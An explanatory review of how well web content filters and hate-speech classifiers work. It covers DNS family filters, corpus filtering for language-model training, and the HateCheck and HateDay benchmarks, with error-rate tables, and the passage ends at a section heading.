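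Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched a free family filter on 1 April 2020 that blocked LGBTQIA+ sites. The filter works through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into the numerical address a computer needs to connect to it. If a site is on the filter's list, the filter withholds the correct address and the page does not load. *The Mistake that Caused 1.1.1.3 to Block LGBTQIA+ Sites Today* explains that Cloudflare had licensed lists from several suppliers, one of which had more than one category called "Adult Content". One of these covered roughly what Google's SafeSearch treats as sexually explicit, and another was broader and included LGBTQIA+ sites. Cloudflare reviewed the narrow category, then put the broad one into the product by mistake.

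The supplier may have labelled all these sites correctly by its own definition, so a test of its accuracy might not have revealed the problem. Users noticed it on the first day. Cloudflare put individual sites on an allow list while it rebuilt the main list, and released the corrected version about two hours after the first report. It also added an automatic check that looks for known harmless sites on the list before each update. The check should prevent a repeat of this mistake, but it protects only the kinds of site that someone thought to include.

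DNS filters also can check only a site's name, so they must treat all its pages alike. A family that wants to block Reddit's adult sections this way has to block all of Reddit. *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, says internet providers' filters have the same limitation. Encryption hides individual pages from the provider, so it can only block a site such as Twitter or YouTube entirely or not at all.

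Even a company that can read every page sometimes judges a whole site at once. According to Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit*, SafeSearch may treat an entire site as explicit if it mixes many explicit pages with others. Google advises owners to move the explicit pages to a separate domain or subdomain. Explicit comments from visitors or an age check that blocks Google's crawler can also cause a site to be classed as explicit. After the owner fixes the problem, Google's classifiers can take two to three months to reprocess the site.

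Lists also go out of date, because sites close and domain names change owners. The clearest figures are for a different kind of list, the sites that British courts have ordered providers to block. Open Rights Group's *About Blocked* reports that the group checked these sites between April and June 2018 and judged 37% of the blocks to be wrong. The errors included domains that were inactive, for sale or in legitimate use. The figure doesn't measure how many entries on adult lists are wrong, but domains on those lists also expire and change owners. Blocking an abandoned domain harms nobody until a new owner opens a business there, with no reason to suspect a block.

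### Complaints about British providers

In 2013, the four largest British broadband providers agreed to offer family filters after pressure from the government. They bought the filters from suppliers such as Symantec, and some providers told people who complained that they had no control over what the supplier blocked. According to Open Rights Group, the providers cited the small number of complaints as evidence that the filters rarely made mistakes. An official working group reported in 2015 that no site owner had complained through the channel it had set up.

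Open Rights Group suspected that most owners did not know. Its volunteers built a public tool that checks a site against the filters of several broadband and mobile companies and forwards requests to unblock it. The report covers 1,881 such requests since 2017, and more than 1,300 complaints succeeded. The sites that providers unblocked included 98 for counselling and mental health and over 55 for charities. At least 59 sites that support victims of domestic violence or sexual abuse had been on a block list at some point, and 14 were still on one.

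The group also searched its database of blocked sites for words that suggested a harmless subject, and found over 1,700 wedding businesses and 730 photography sites that may have been blocked by mistake. The report has a section on companies that unblock drains. A plausible reason they were blocked is that "unblock" is also a common word on sites that help people get round filters.

These numbers show what kinds of site the filters block by mistake, but not how often. By the time of the report, the group had indexed over 35 million sites and found about 760,000, or 2%, on at least one block list. Most of those may well be pornography. Likewise, the 19% from the group's 2014 tests is the share of sites that at least one filter blocked for any reason, rightly or wrongly.

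A test of about 9,000 Scottish charities' websites comes closer to measuring an error rate, because few charities publish anything unsuitable for children. At least one provider blocked around 50 of the sites, or 0.6%. These included the sites of a project for people under 25 with questions about their sexuality and a service for young women who have survived rape and abuse, so even a low error rate could keep people from finding help in a crisis.

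In 2018, providers took eight days on average to deal with a request, and Vodafone took 21. Of 1,072 reports to networks that year, 294 went missing, and the group believed about half of those should have led to a site being unblocked. Shops also suffered because customers believed the filter. Rebecca Struthers, whose watchmaking business Virgin Media had blocked, thought people would sooner trust a large provider than a small firm they had never heard of.

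Some of the disputed blocks were policy rather than error. Several filters have an alcohol category, so the supplier may have intended to block a wine merchant. The report's better objection is that the same filters did not block supermarkets, which sell the same bottles.

### Testing filters on a million domains

A researcher can get closer to real error rates by choosing the sites first and then checking which ones a filter blocks. In *To Block Or Not To Block?* (2025), Liberato, Affinito and colleagues did this with the million most popular domains on the Tranco list, a ranking researchers often use. They tested six products, one at three levels of strictness. They took the labels from a commercial service run by the network company Cisco, which had a category for 779,591 of the domains. They merged its 211 categories into broader ones and compared what each product blocked.

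Most of the products filter through DNS, so the researchers could look up each domain and see whether they received its real IP address, a false one or nothing. Norton Family works differently, so they fetched each page and looked for signs of Norton's warning notice.

| Filter (tested 2025) | Adult content | Hate and discrimination | Fitness and medicine | News and media | Education and research |
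|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-Link router | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Netgear router, "Child" | 5.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 28.2% | 2.8% |
| Netgear router, "Teen" | 5.6% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Netgear router, "Adult" | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ASUS router | 63.8% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenDNS FamilyShield | 73.5% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DNS0.eu Kids | 70.5% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
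| Norton Family | 74.5% | 46.1% | 15.6% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

The table gives the share of domains in each category that each filter blocked. The first column is recall for adult content, and the last three mostly measure overblocking. Even the best filters missed about a quarter of adult domains. The hate column covers only 152 domains, so a difference of a few percentage points amounts to only a few sites.

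OpenDNS and Norton have almost the same recall but very different precision. OpenDNS caught 73.5% of the 33,368 adult domains, or about 24,500. It blocked about 26,000 domains in total, so roughly 94% of what it blocked was adult content. Norton caught about 24,900 adult domains but blocked 322,870 in total, which gives a precision of 8%. Counting the gambling sites it blocked as correct raises this to about 13%. Norton may also have blocked some other kinds of site on purpose, but that probably doesn't explain why it blocked one education site in eight.

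The Netgear router had the strangest results. Its "Child" setting blocked over a quarter of news sites, which a parent of a small child might reasonably want, but only 5% of adult sites. Stricter settings also allowed many domains that looser ones blocked, and parents who choose the strictest setting for safety would have no way of knowing this. "Teen" allowed 826 of the 3,739 domains that "Adult" blocked, and "Child" allowed 2,679 of the 6,866 that "Teen" blocked.

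The TP-Link router blocks any domain that contains one of up to 31 keywords the owner chooses. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a list of keywords, as a busy parent might. With that list, the router blocked over a quarter of adult domains, several times as many as Netgear, and under 1% of domains in the harmless categories. Keywords work because many adult and gambling sites put their subject in their name to attract visitors. Hateful sites rarely do this, so keywords are nearly useless against them.

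The ASUS router forwards every request to Cloudflare's family filter and does no filtering itself, so it repeats any mistake in Cloudflare's list.

These percentages depend heavily on Cisco's labels. Cisco has owned OpenDNS since 2015, so OpenDNS's high precision may partly reflect shared data. The "adult" category also combines pornography with dating sites. This makes a filter that deliberately allows dating sites appear to miss adult content, and its real recall for pornography may be higher than the table shows. Another 220,409 domains, mostly less popular sites, had no label.

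The Norton figures may be too low in every column. Between ranks 420,000 and 600,000, the researchers recorded Norton blocking only about 4% of domains, against 32% for the list as a whole. There is no obvious reason for a filter to block so few sites of middling popularity, so the measurement may have failed for part of the list. The researchers also left out subdomains, and they tested each product only once, so they could not see how the products' lists change.

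The gains from stricter filtering were already too small to justify the harm two decades earlier. In 2002, University of Michigan researchers tested six school and library filters for the health policy foundation KFF. The Advocate's *Study: Internet filters block sexual health, HIV/AIDS information* reported that the filters blocked nearly 9% of sexual-health sites at their loosest setting and about half at their strictest. Blocked pages included government information on sexually transmitted diseases and birth control. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) adds that the stricter settings blocked only slightly more pornography. The products have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date, but OpenDNS and Norton now show much the same tradeoff.

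### Reading the page instead

A filter that reads the page can recognise a sexual-health clinic whose address looks suspicious, or a pornographic site with an innocent name. Largillier and colleagues showed that this can work well even with little data. They picked 226 pages by hand, 120 of them adult, and used them to train ten small decision trees. Each tree checks a few conditions, such as whether more than 5% of the terms on a list appear on the page. The lists include categories from pornographic sites, 8,825 performers' names and common searches. The filter labels a page adult if most of the trees classify it that way. Because missing an adult page seemed worse than blocking a harmless one, they weighted a miss 20 times as heavily in training.

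On 1,153 new pages, the filter was right 97.2% of the time.

| | Filter says adult | Filter says safe |
|---|---|---|
| 839 adult pages | 821 | 18 |
| 314 safe pages | 14 | 300 |

The filter's precision in this test was 98.3%, but nearly three-quarters of the test pages were adult. Among the domains that Cisco had labelled for the 2025 study, only 4.3% were adult. The filter wrongly flagged 14 of 314 safe pages, or 4.5%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision at 4.3% prevalence would be about 50%, meaning about half the pages it blocked would be harmless. Precision could be even lower, because the 314 pages were "totally safe" and may have included few difficult cases such as sex education.

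Largillier and colleagues also looked at what the filter missed. It missed some video sites because they had pictures and films but hardly any explicit text. It also did poorly on the sexuality sections of general discussion forums, though these are harder to judge because the discussions were only mildly explicit.

Once the complete system has flagged three pages from one site, it adds the whole domain to a ban list. This saves time but magnifies the errors. If each harmless page had an independent 4.5% chance of a false flag, a harmless site with 100 pages would have about an 83% chance of a ban. In practice the errors would cluster on certain sites. A gardening site might never get three flags, while a clinic's site that discusses sex on every page could get them almost at once.

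Reading pages also takes time, so many systems check the address first. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* describes a common arrangement in which a quick check covers all traffic and a slower one examines only what the first flags. In an adult-content filter built this way, the second check can clear a harmless page with a suspicious address but cannot catch a pornographic page that the first check let through.

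### Language models and addresses

A language model can classify an address without special training, and it may already know the site from its training data. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2025), in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, used such models to look for adult sites in part of the Tranco list instead of building a special-purpose filter. To measure how much a model gains from visiting a site, the current version of the paper, from 2026, tests five openly available models, first with only the address and then with a browser that could load the page.

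One test used 3,785 sites in 13 general categories such as news and business. A site could belong to several, so the researchers scored the overlap between each model's categories and the correct ones. If a site belongs to news and business and a model predicts only news, the overlap is one out of two, or 0.5. The models averaged 0.44 to 0.59 from the address alone and 0.56 to 0.71 when they could visit the site. These scores are probably a little too low, because the volunteers who labelled the sites often left out categories that also applied.

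In another test, the models had to name the country whose people a site mainly serves. For addresses with general endings such as ".com", they were right 39% to 53% of the time without visiting the site and 69% to 91% when they visited it. Their results on the full set were much better, because an ending such as ".de" identifies the country. Adult sites' addresses probably also differ in how much they reveal. A filter can catch an address containing "porn" without a language model, but for a name like OnlyFans the model must either recognise the brand or visit the site. Brand knowledge won't help with a site that opened after the model's training.

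Speed is the other obstacle. Bozzolan and colleagues needed 3 to 39 seconds per site on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to prepare a list in advance but much too slow to check each address while someone waits for a page.

### Filtering the text that language models learn from

Companies that train language models also filter out adult websites, but on a far larger scale. They usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that includes plenty of pornography and spam. If the filter wrongly removes a page, no reader sees a block page and no shop owner complains, as they might with a parental control. The model learns from less text about the subjects that the filter removes.

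Builders of earlier corpora filtered pages by their text. C4, a widely used collection from 2020, left out any page containing a word on a banned list. Penedo and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Dodge and colleagues, which found that this had also removed legal and medical pages. They also cite evidence that classifiers trained to detect toxic text remove too much writing by and about minorities. A court judgment in a rape case contains words that a banned-word list would catch, as does a discussion among gay men about their health.

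For these reasons, Penedo and colleagues filtered adult pages by address alone when they built RefinedWeb, a corpus of five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the Falcon language models. The address check also takes little computation, since it runs before the heavy processing. It combines the word rules described above with a list of 4.6 million banned domains, originally meant for universities. About 99% of these domains are in the list's adult category. Only 390 are in the category for hate and racism, so the list blocks very little hateful text.

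The list also had errors. In a sample of 832 million pages, Penedo and colleagues found that it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They then inspected every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages. Some were blogging platforms and news sites about popular culture. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but they were so large that they accounted for a significant part of everything the list removed. Correcting them was worth a few hours' work, but the smaller entries went unchecked. The inspection would probably have missed a wrongly listed counselling service or local charity, since such a site is unlikely to have 4,000 pages.

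Text classifiers can still influence a filter that judges pages by address. Penedo and colleagues chose words for their rules by looking at pages that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, had given extreme scores. If ToxicBERT scores pages too high because they contain certain identity terms, those terms are more likely to be considered for the rules. A person had to approve each word, which is a real safeguard, but the Apple case shows that a rule about addresses can exclude a whole group as easily as a rule about text. A fair test would compare how much the filter removes from, for example, LGBTQ health sites and other health sites.

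A language model would have been too slow to use instead. At three seconds per address, one graphics processor would take about 80 years to check the sample of 832 million pages.

Other builders kept filtering by content. According to Penedo and colleagues, DeepMind's MassiveWeb corpus relied on Google's SafeSearch, so it may have inherited SafeSearch's judgments of whole sites. Another method, not designed for adult content, trains a small language model on good text such as Wikipedia and drops the web pages that the model predicts worst. *What's in the Box?* (2021) found that this removed many sexual pages from a Common Crawl sample but missed much of the hate speech. One likely reason is that many pornographic pages are strings of search terms, which look nothing like an encyclopedia, while a racist essay can have ordinary grammar.

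*Dolma* (2024) describes a later corpus of three trillion tokens, whose builders returned to classifying pages by their text. They trained two small, fast classifiers, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content, on the comments that Jigsaw had collected for its toxicity competition. This brings back the risk that Penedo and colleagues wanted to avoid and adds a shift in inputs, because classifiers trained on short comments are applied to product pages, court reports and fiction. In the builders' tests, a small language model did better after training on filtered web text than on unfiltered text. That supports filtering, but the model could have improved in the same way even if the filter had removed thousands of pages of medical advice along with the pornography.

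## HateCheck: short tests for one skill at a time

A classifier's average score does not show which kinds of text it gets wrong. To find out, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 English texts, averaging about nine words, sorted into 29 tests that each check one ability. They borrowed this approach, called functional testing, from software engineering, where programmers check each thing a program should do using inputs whose correct output they already know. The tests need only a classifier's answers, so anyone can run them on a commercial service without seeing how it works.

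### Building the tests

The researchers began with 59 abilities drawn from earlier studies and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse to object to it, so the researchers included tests of counter-speech. They left out anything that depends on the surrounding conversation, and anything people disagree about, such as hateful jokes.

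Of the 29 remaining tests, 18 contain different forms of hate and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which a program fills with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The first version had 3,901 cases, of which 3,495 came from 460 templates. The researchers wrote the other 406 one by one.

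Five trained annotators then judged each case, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. On 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other case from the same templates, 173 in all, because removing only the disputed versions would have left some groups with fewer cases than others. The kappa is high partly because HateCheck leaves out the posts that moderators argue about, so its cases have clear right answers.

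### One pair of sentences

Each harmless case is a hateful one with a small change. For example, "Immigrants are scum" belongs to the test of dehumanising statements, and "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" belongs to a test of counter-speech. A filter that looks for a group's name next to an insult wrongly flags the second sentence, while a filter that flags nothing misses the first. To get both right, a classifier has to use the words around the quotation.

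Perspective correctly classified 98.6% of the dehumanising statements but 15.6% of the statements that quote hate to condemn it. If an ordinary test set contains few such quotations, even a failure this large barely changes the average score.

### What four classifiers got wrong

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. In January 2021 they tested SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service from Two Hat. They also trained two copies of BERT, then close to the best available model, each on a widely used collection of tweets: BERT-D on about 25,000 tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, and BERT-F on about 100,000 collected by Founta and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of cases each classifier got right.

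| Test | BERT-D | BERT-F | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | | | | |
| Open hatred ("I hate immigrants") | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Dehumanising statement | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit insult ("belong in a zoo") | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct threat | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hate with swear words | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
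| Negated positive statement ("lives do not matter") | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| **Harmless** | | | | |
| Swearing without hate | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise for a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
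| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Insult to an individual | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| **All 29 tests** | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Overall accuracy can be misleading because 68.8% of the test cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score higher than both BERT models and SiftNinja.

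Perspective and the BERT models handled swearing well in both hateful and non-hateful sentences, so they were not simply flagging rude words. But they flagged hateful phrases even when the phrases were negated or quoted. Perspective correctly classified only five of the 133 sentences that negate hate as non-hateful. It also flagged nearly half the sentences that praise a group. Audits of commercial services have since examined this kind of over-moderation more closely.

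Results for reclaimed slurs depended on the word. Perspective accepted 12 of 15 friendly uses of "queer" but none of the 51 friendly uses of three other slurs. BERT-D flagged all 15 friendly uses of "queer".

The classifiers also differed in how evenly they treated the seven groups. On sentences identical except for the group's name, BERT-D correctly classified 34.9% of those about women and 69% to 74% of those about every other group. BERT-F did worst on disabled people, at 37.1%, followed by women at 52.3% and immigrants at 58.9%. Perspective stayed between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven. SiftNinja was also fairly even, at 23% to 28%, but only because it missed nearly all the hate.

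### What a pass and a failure prove

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness, not that it has the ability in general. SiftNinja let through every sentence praising a group, but also 92% of the sentences expressing open hatred. Letting harmless text through is therefore evidence of skill only if the classifier also catches the hateful counterpart.

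A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A classifier that flags 128 of 133 sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" has a problem with negated hate, even if its average score on other tests is high. But the test does not identify the cause. The two BERT models had the same design but were trained on different tweets, and they failed on different groups, which suggests that the tweets caused those failures. Both did badly on negated hate, which could mean that neither collection had enough examples of it or that the design handled negation poorly.

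As with Beat the Machine, the results do not show how often an error occurs in actual use. The tests are also smaller than they seem. For example, the 140 cases of open hatred are 20 sentences, each repeated for seven groups, so one awkward sentence can change the result by five percentage points.

### How newer systems do

The models in the table are more than five years old. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) ran HateCheck on three services in April and May 2025. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran it on four language models in September 2026. Balanced accuracy allows a comparison with the first results. It is the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless cases, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

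| System | Tested | Hateful cases right | Harmless cases right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiftNinja | January 2021 | 9% | 87% | 48% |
| BERT-D | 2020–21 | 76% | 36% | 56% |
| BERT-F | 2020–21 | 66% | 49% | 57% |
| Perspective | December 2020 | 90% | 48% | 69% |
| Perspective | April–May 2025 | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | April–May 2025 | 81% | 97% | 89% |
| OpenAI moderation service | April–May 2025 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
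| Four language models | September 2026 | | | 95% to 97% |

The 2025 rows count only each service's hate category. Both studies of Perspective used the same score and threshold, so the service must have changed between them. It had become much better at passing harmless text and somewhat worse at catching hate.

Willats and colleagues work for Contextual AI, which was promoting its own classifier in the paper. The counts for that classifier are wrong, since its 2,529 hits and 171 misses add up to 137 more hateful cases than HateCheck has. The counts for the other services are consistent.

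Not all language models do well. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, a 2025 paper that tested three openly available models with different definitions of hate, reports that Llama-3 got 94% of counter-speech quotations wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the weakest of Wang and Song's four models on this test, got 146 of the 173 quotations right, compared with 27 for Perspective in 2020. When it was wrong, its explanations identified the text as a quotation but still treated the words as objectionable.

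Wang and Song also tested whether models treat groups unevenly. For each hateful template, they calculated a group's excess error, which is the error on that group minus the average error on the other six. For example, if a model misses the versions about women and one other group, the excess for women is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Averaged over 325 templates, the excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced Hy4's excess for women only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Hy4 also did worse on immigrants with the definition, because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration.

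Some of this gap may come from the templates. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat against "that woman" is not obviously a threat against her because she is a woman. A model that treats the two differently may be correct. The wording of the templates doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", though. All four models came from Chinese companies, so the gap may be different in models from elsewhere.

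Even a near-perfect HateCheck score depends on the groups named in the templates. Willats and colleagues filled the templates with three new groups: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). OpenAI's F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.923, Llama Guard's from 0.887 to 0.420 and Perspective's from 0.851 to 0.143. The drops partly reflect policy, since many definitions of hate speech, including HateCheck's, do not protect voters or subcultures. A platform with a broader policy therefore cannot rely on a service's HateCheck score.

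### Are the sentences too simple?

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, objected that HateCheck's sentences are simpler than what people write online, and that one template for seven groups cannot include the specific accusations people make against each. They asked GPT-3.5 to write new cases for 24 of the tests, leaving out the five on spelling. A second language model then checked that each text fitted its test. For negated hate, it checked that the text contained a negation. A program then deleted the negating words, and the model checked whether the remaining text was hateful. Of 5,874 texts, 4,731 passed.

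The new texts repeat each other less. The older model GPT-2 could also predict their words more easily, which suggests that they are more natural. This evidence is weak, because text from one language model may be easy for a related one to predict even if people would never write it.

Jin and colleagues then tested HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, on both sets. It did worse on the new cases in 13 tests, better in eight and about the same in three. Ten of those 13 were tests of hateful text. In three tests, including the one for hate phrased as a question, the gap reached as much as 30%. HateCheck's example asks why all members of a group are "repulsive", while GPT-3.5 wrote "Do gays not see that their relationships are unnatural?", which has no insulting word for a classifier to find. HateBERT's high scores on the original templates had therefore overstated how well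 it recognised hate, as the objection predicted.

When Jin and colleagues had people check a sample of the generated cases, about 7% of the labels were wrong, so some of HateBERT's apparent errors may be correct answers. One case that calls for the eradication of all heterosexuals was labelled harmless, although HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation. GPT-3.5 also did poorly on slurs that have an innocent second meaning. One of its examples was "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" Generated text is useful for finding forms of hate that the templates omit, but templates are better for checking whether a classifier treats groups alike. Neither replaces a test on real posts, which Röttger and colleagues recommend using alongside HateCheck.

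### Training for the test

HateCheck's cases have been freely available online since the paper came out, so a developer could train a classifier on them, or a language model's training data could include them. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) measured the effect of such exposure by training BERT models on part of HateCheck and testing them on held-out parts.

When the researchers held out one group, such as Muslims, from training, the models still improved on that group because they had seen the same sentences about other groups. When they held out one test, the models improved by less. A model that had not trained on hate expressed by negating a positive statement could still learn something from the test of negated hate. When they held out a whole class of related tests, such as all those involving negation, the improvement disappeared. The models had learned little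 that carried over to kinds of sentence they hadn't trained on.

Training on HateCheck also made the models worse at classifying ordinary tweets. One harmless tweet, which asked for a scholarship, had spaces between most of its letters. Before the training, the model gave it a 98% chance of being harmless, and afterwards 1%. All the HateCheck cases with spaced-out letters are hateful, so the model had probably learned that the spacing was a sign of hate. Harmless sentences with odd spacing would have exposed this shortcut, but the spelling tests have no harmless counterparts.

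*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, a follow-up from 2023, found that training on ordinary data and the tests together reduces the damage. A developer who wants to train on HateCheck should therefore mix in real posts and hold back entire classes of test for the final check. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a developer did so. The new-group experiment does not rule out memorisation either, because a model that had memorised the templates would probably also do well when they contained a new group's name.

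### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It left out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a second, non-hateful meaning, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the total as 36,582 cases.

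*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers corrected machine translations of 655 templates. Local experts chose which groups to cover based on each country's laws, so the Philippine and Vietnamese versions include people living with HIV, and the Thai version includes vulnerable workers. The researchers also used a regional language model to write 19,802 longer, more colloquial cases. The table compares the F1 scores of OpenAI's o3 and a DeepSeek model on the template cases and the model-written ones.

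| Language | o3, templates | o3, generated | DeepSeek, templates | DeepSeek, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Tagalog | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Both models did worse on the colloquial cases in every language. Bad test cases may explain some of the drop, since only 72% of a sample of 400 generated cases met the researchers' standards. But the small model Ministral did better on the generated cases in three of the four languages.

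Ng and colleagues conclude in their abstract that slang was the hardest problem, but none of the 22 tests in these languages isolates slang. On the template cases, models scored lowest on counter-speech and also did poorly on negated hate, much as in English. Implicit hate was harder in the generated cases, where models without extra training often scored below 0.5. Models trained on labelled social media posts typically scored 0.7 to 0.9. But the same kind of training made some models worse at recognising implicit hate in the Indonesian template cases, perhaps because the posts contained mostly open abuse.

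The researchers also write that language models have made detecting hate speech in such short texts "a trivial matter". The English results support that claim better than their own results do, since o3 reached only 0.80 in Thai. Their templates also don't mix languages, although people in the region often combine English with Tagalog or Indonesian online, sometimes to get past filters.

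## HateDay: classifiers tested on a random day of Twitter

A classifier that does well on HateCheck's short, clear sentences may still do badly on real posts. Tonneau and colleagues tested public classifiers on HateDay, a random sample of tweets from a single day that they had people label. Average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on the datasets academics usually use and 87.2% on HateCheck.

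Much of that fall is because hate is rare on Twitter, which lowers average precision even if a classifier separates hateful from harmless text as well as before. The rest comes from mistakes that were hard to see in the older tests.

### Sampling one day

The tweets come from an archive of everything posted publicly on Twitter in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million tweets by 40 million users. The archive's creators collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, so Twitter had little time to remove anything first. Tonneau and colleagues left out retweets and drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), for a total of 240,000.

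Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the tweet got the label most of them chose. On average 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common. There were 2.5 for every hateful tweet in French and 19 in Portuguese.

Political groups, racial groups and women were among the most common targets. Attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", made up 66% of the hate in German, and religious hate made up 41% of the hate in India. None of the seven groups HateCheck covers is political.

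*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the work with 30,000 random tweets per language and country from the same day. It also changed the definition to follow Twitter's own rules, which did not protect political groups. The average hateful share across the eight languages fell to 0.29%, and the German share fell from 1.0% to 0.25%.

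### Results by language and country

For each language, the researchers tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers, Perspective's "identity attack" score, and two small language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. The 9.4% is an average over Perspective, both language models and the best open classifier, in all twelve samples. It includes weaker classifiers that nobody would choose for real moderation. The average for only the best classifier in each sample is about 20%.

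The language models did worst, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This allows only four scores, so all the tweets a model called hateful three times were tied for first. These ties matter because average precision on rare items depends heavily on the order at the top of the ranking.

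The table shows the best result in each sample. The last column is the 2026 result divided by the score of a random ranking, which roughly equals the share of hateful tweets.

| Sample | Best average precision, 2024 paper | Best average precision, 2026 paper | Hateful share, 2026 paper | 2026 result compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | 31% | 0.60% | 50 times |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 28% | 0.32% | 90 times |
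| German | 19.3% | 12% | 0.25% | 50 times |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 21% | 0.11% | 200 times |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 8% | 0.12% | 65 times |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 8% | 0.25% | 30 times |
| English | 10.1% | 11% | 0.19% | 60 times |
| Turkish | 6.5% | 2% | 0.50% | 4 times |
| India | 42.9% | 28% | 0.56% | 50 times |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | 5% | 0.17% | 30 times |
| United States | 12.3% | 7% | 0.17% | 40 times |
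| Kenya | 9.1% | 10% | 0.20% | 50 times |

In the first paper, the best classifiers averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in the other three. The gap comes mostly from French and Spanish. English, which has more labelled data than any other language, did no better than Arabic or Indonesian.

The classifiers fail most clearly on Turkish. Turkish tweets have one of the highest shares of hate, which should make a good score easier, yet the best classifier, Perspective, was only four times better than chance. Perspective does not officially support Turkish. The other multiples of chance are harder to compare because they tend to grow as hate gets rarer, even when the classifier is no better. They also rest on few hateful tweets, such as 32 out of 30,000 for the Portuguese figure and 31 out of 20,000 for the first paper's Kenyan result.

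The strongest early evidence for local classifiers came from Nigeria, where a model built for Nigerian Twitter scored 30.9% and Perspective scored 8.6% on the same tweets. Tonneau and colleagues suggested that the model had benefited from a definition of hate close to their own. In the 2026 paper, however, Perspective was the best classifier for Nigeria, at 5%. The Nigerian model was tested again, so it must have scored 5% or less. The new definition and the larger sample may explain part of the drop, but the drop is so large that the first result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

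### How much of the fall is due to rarity

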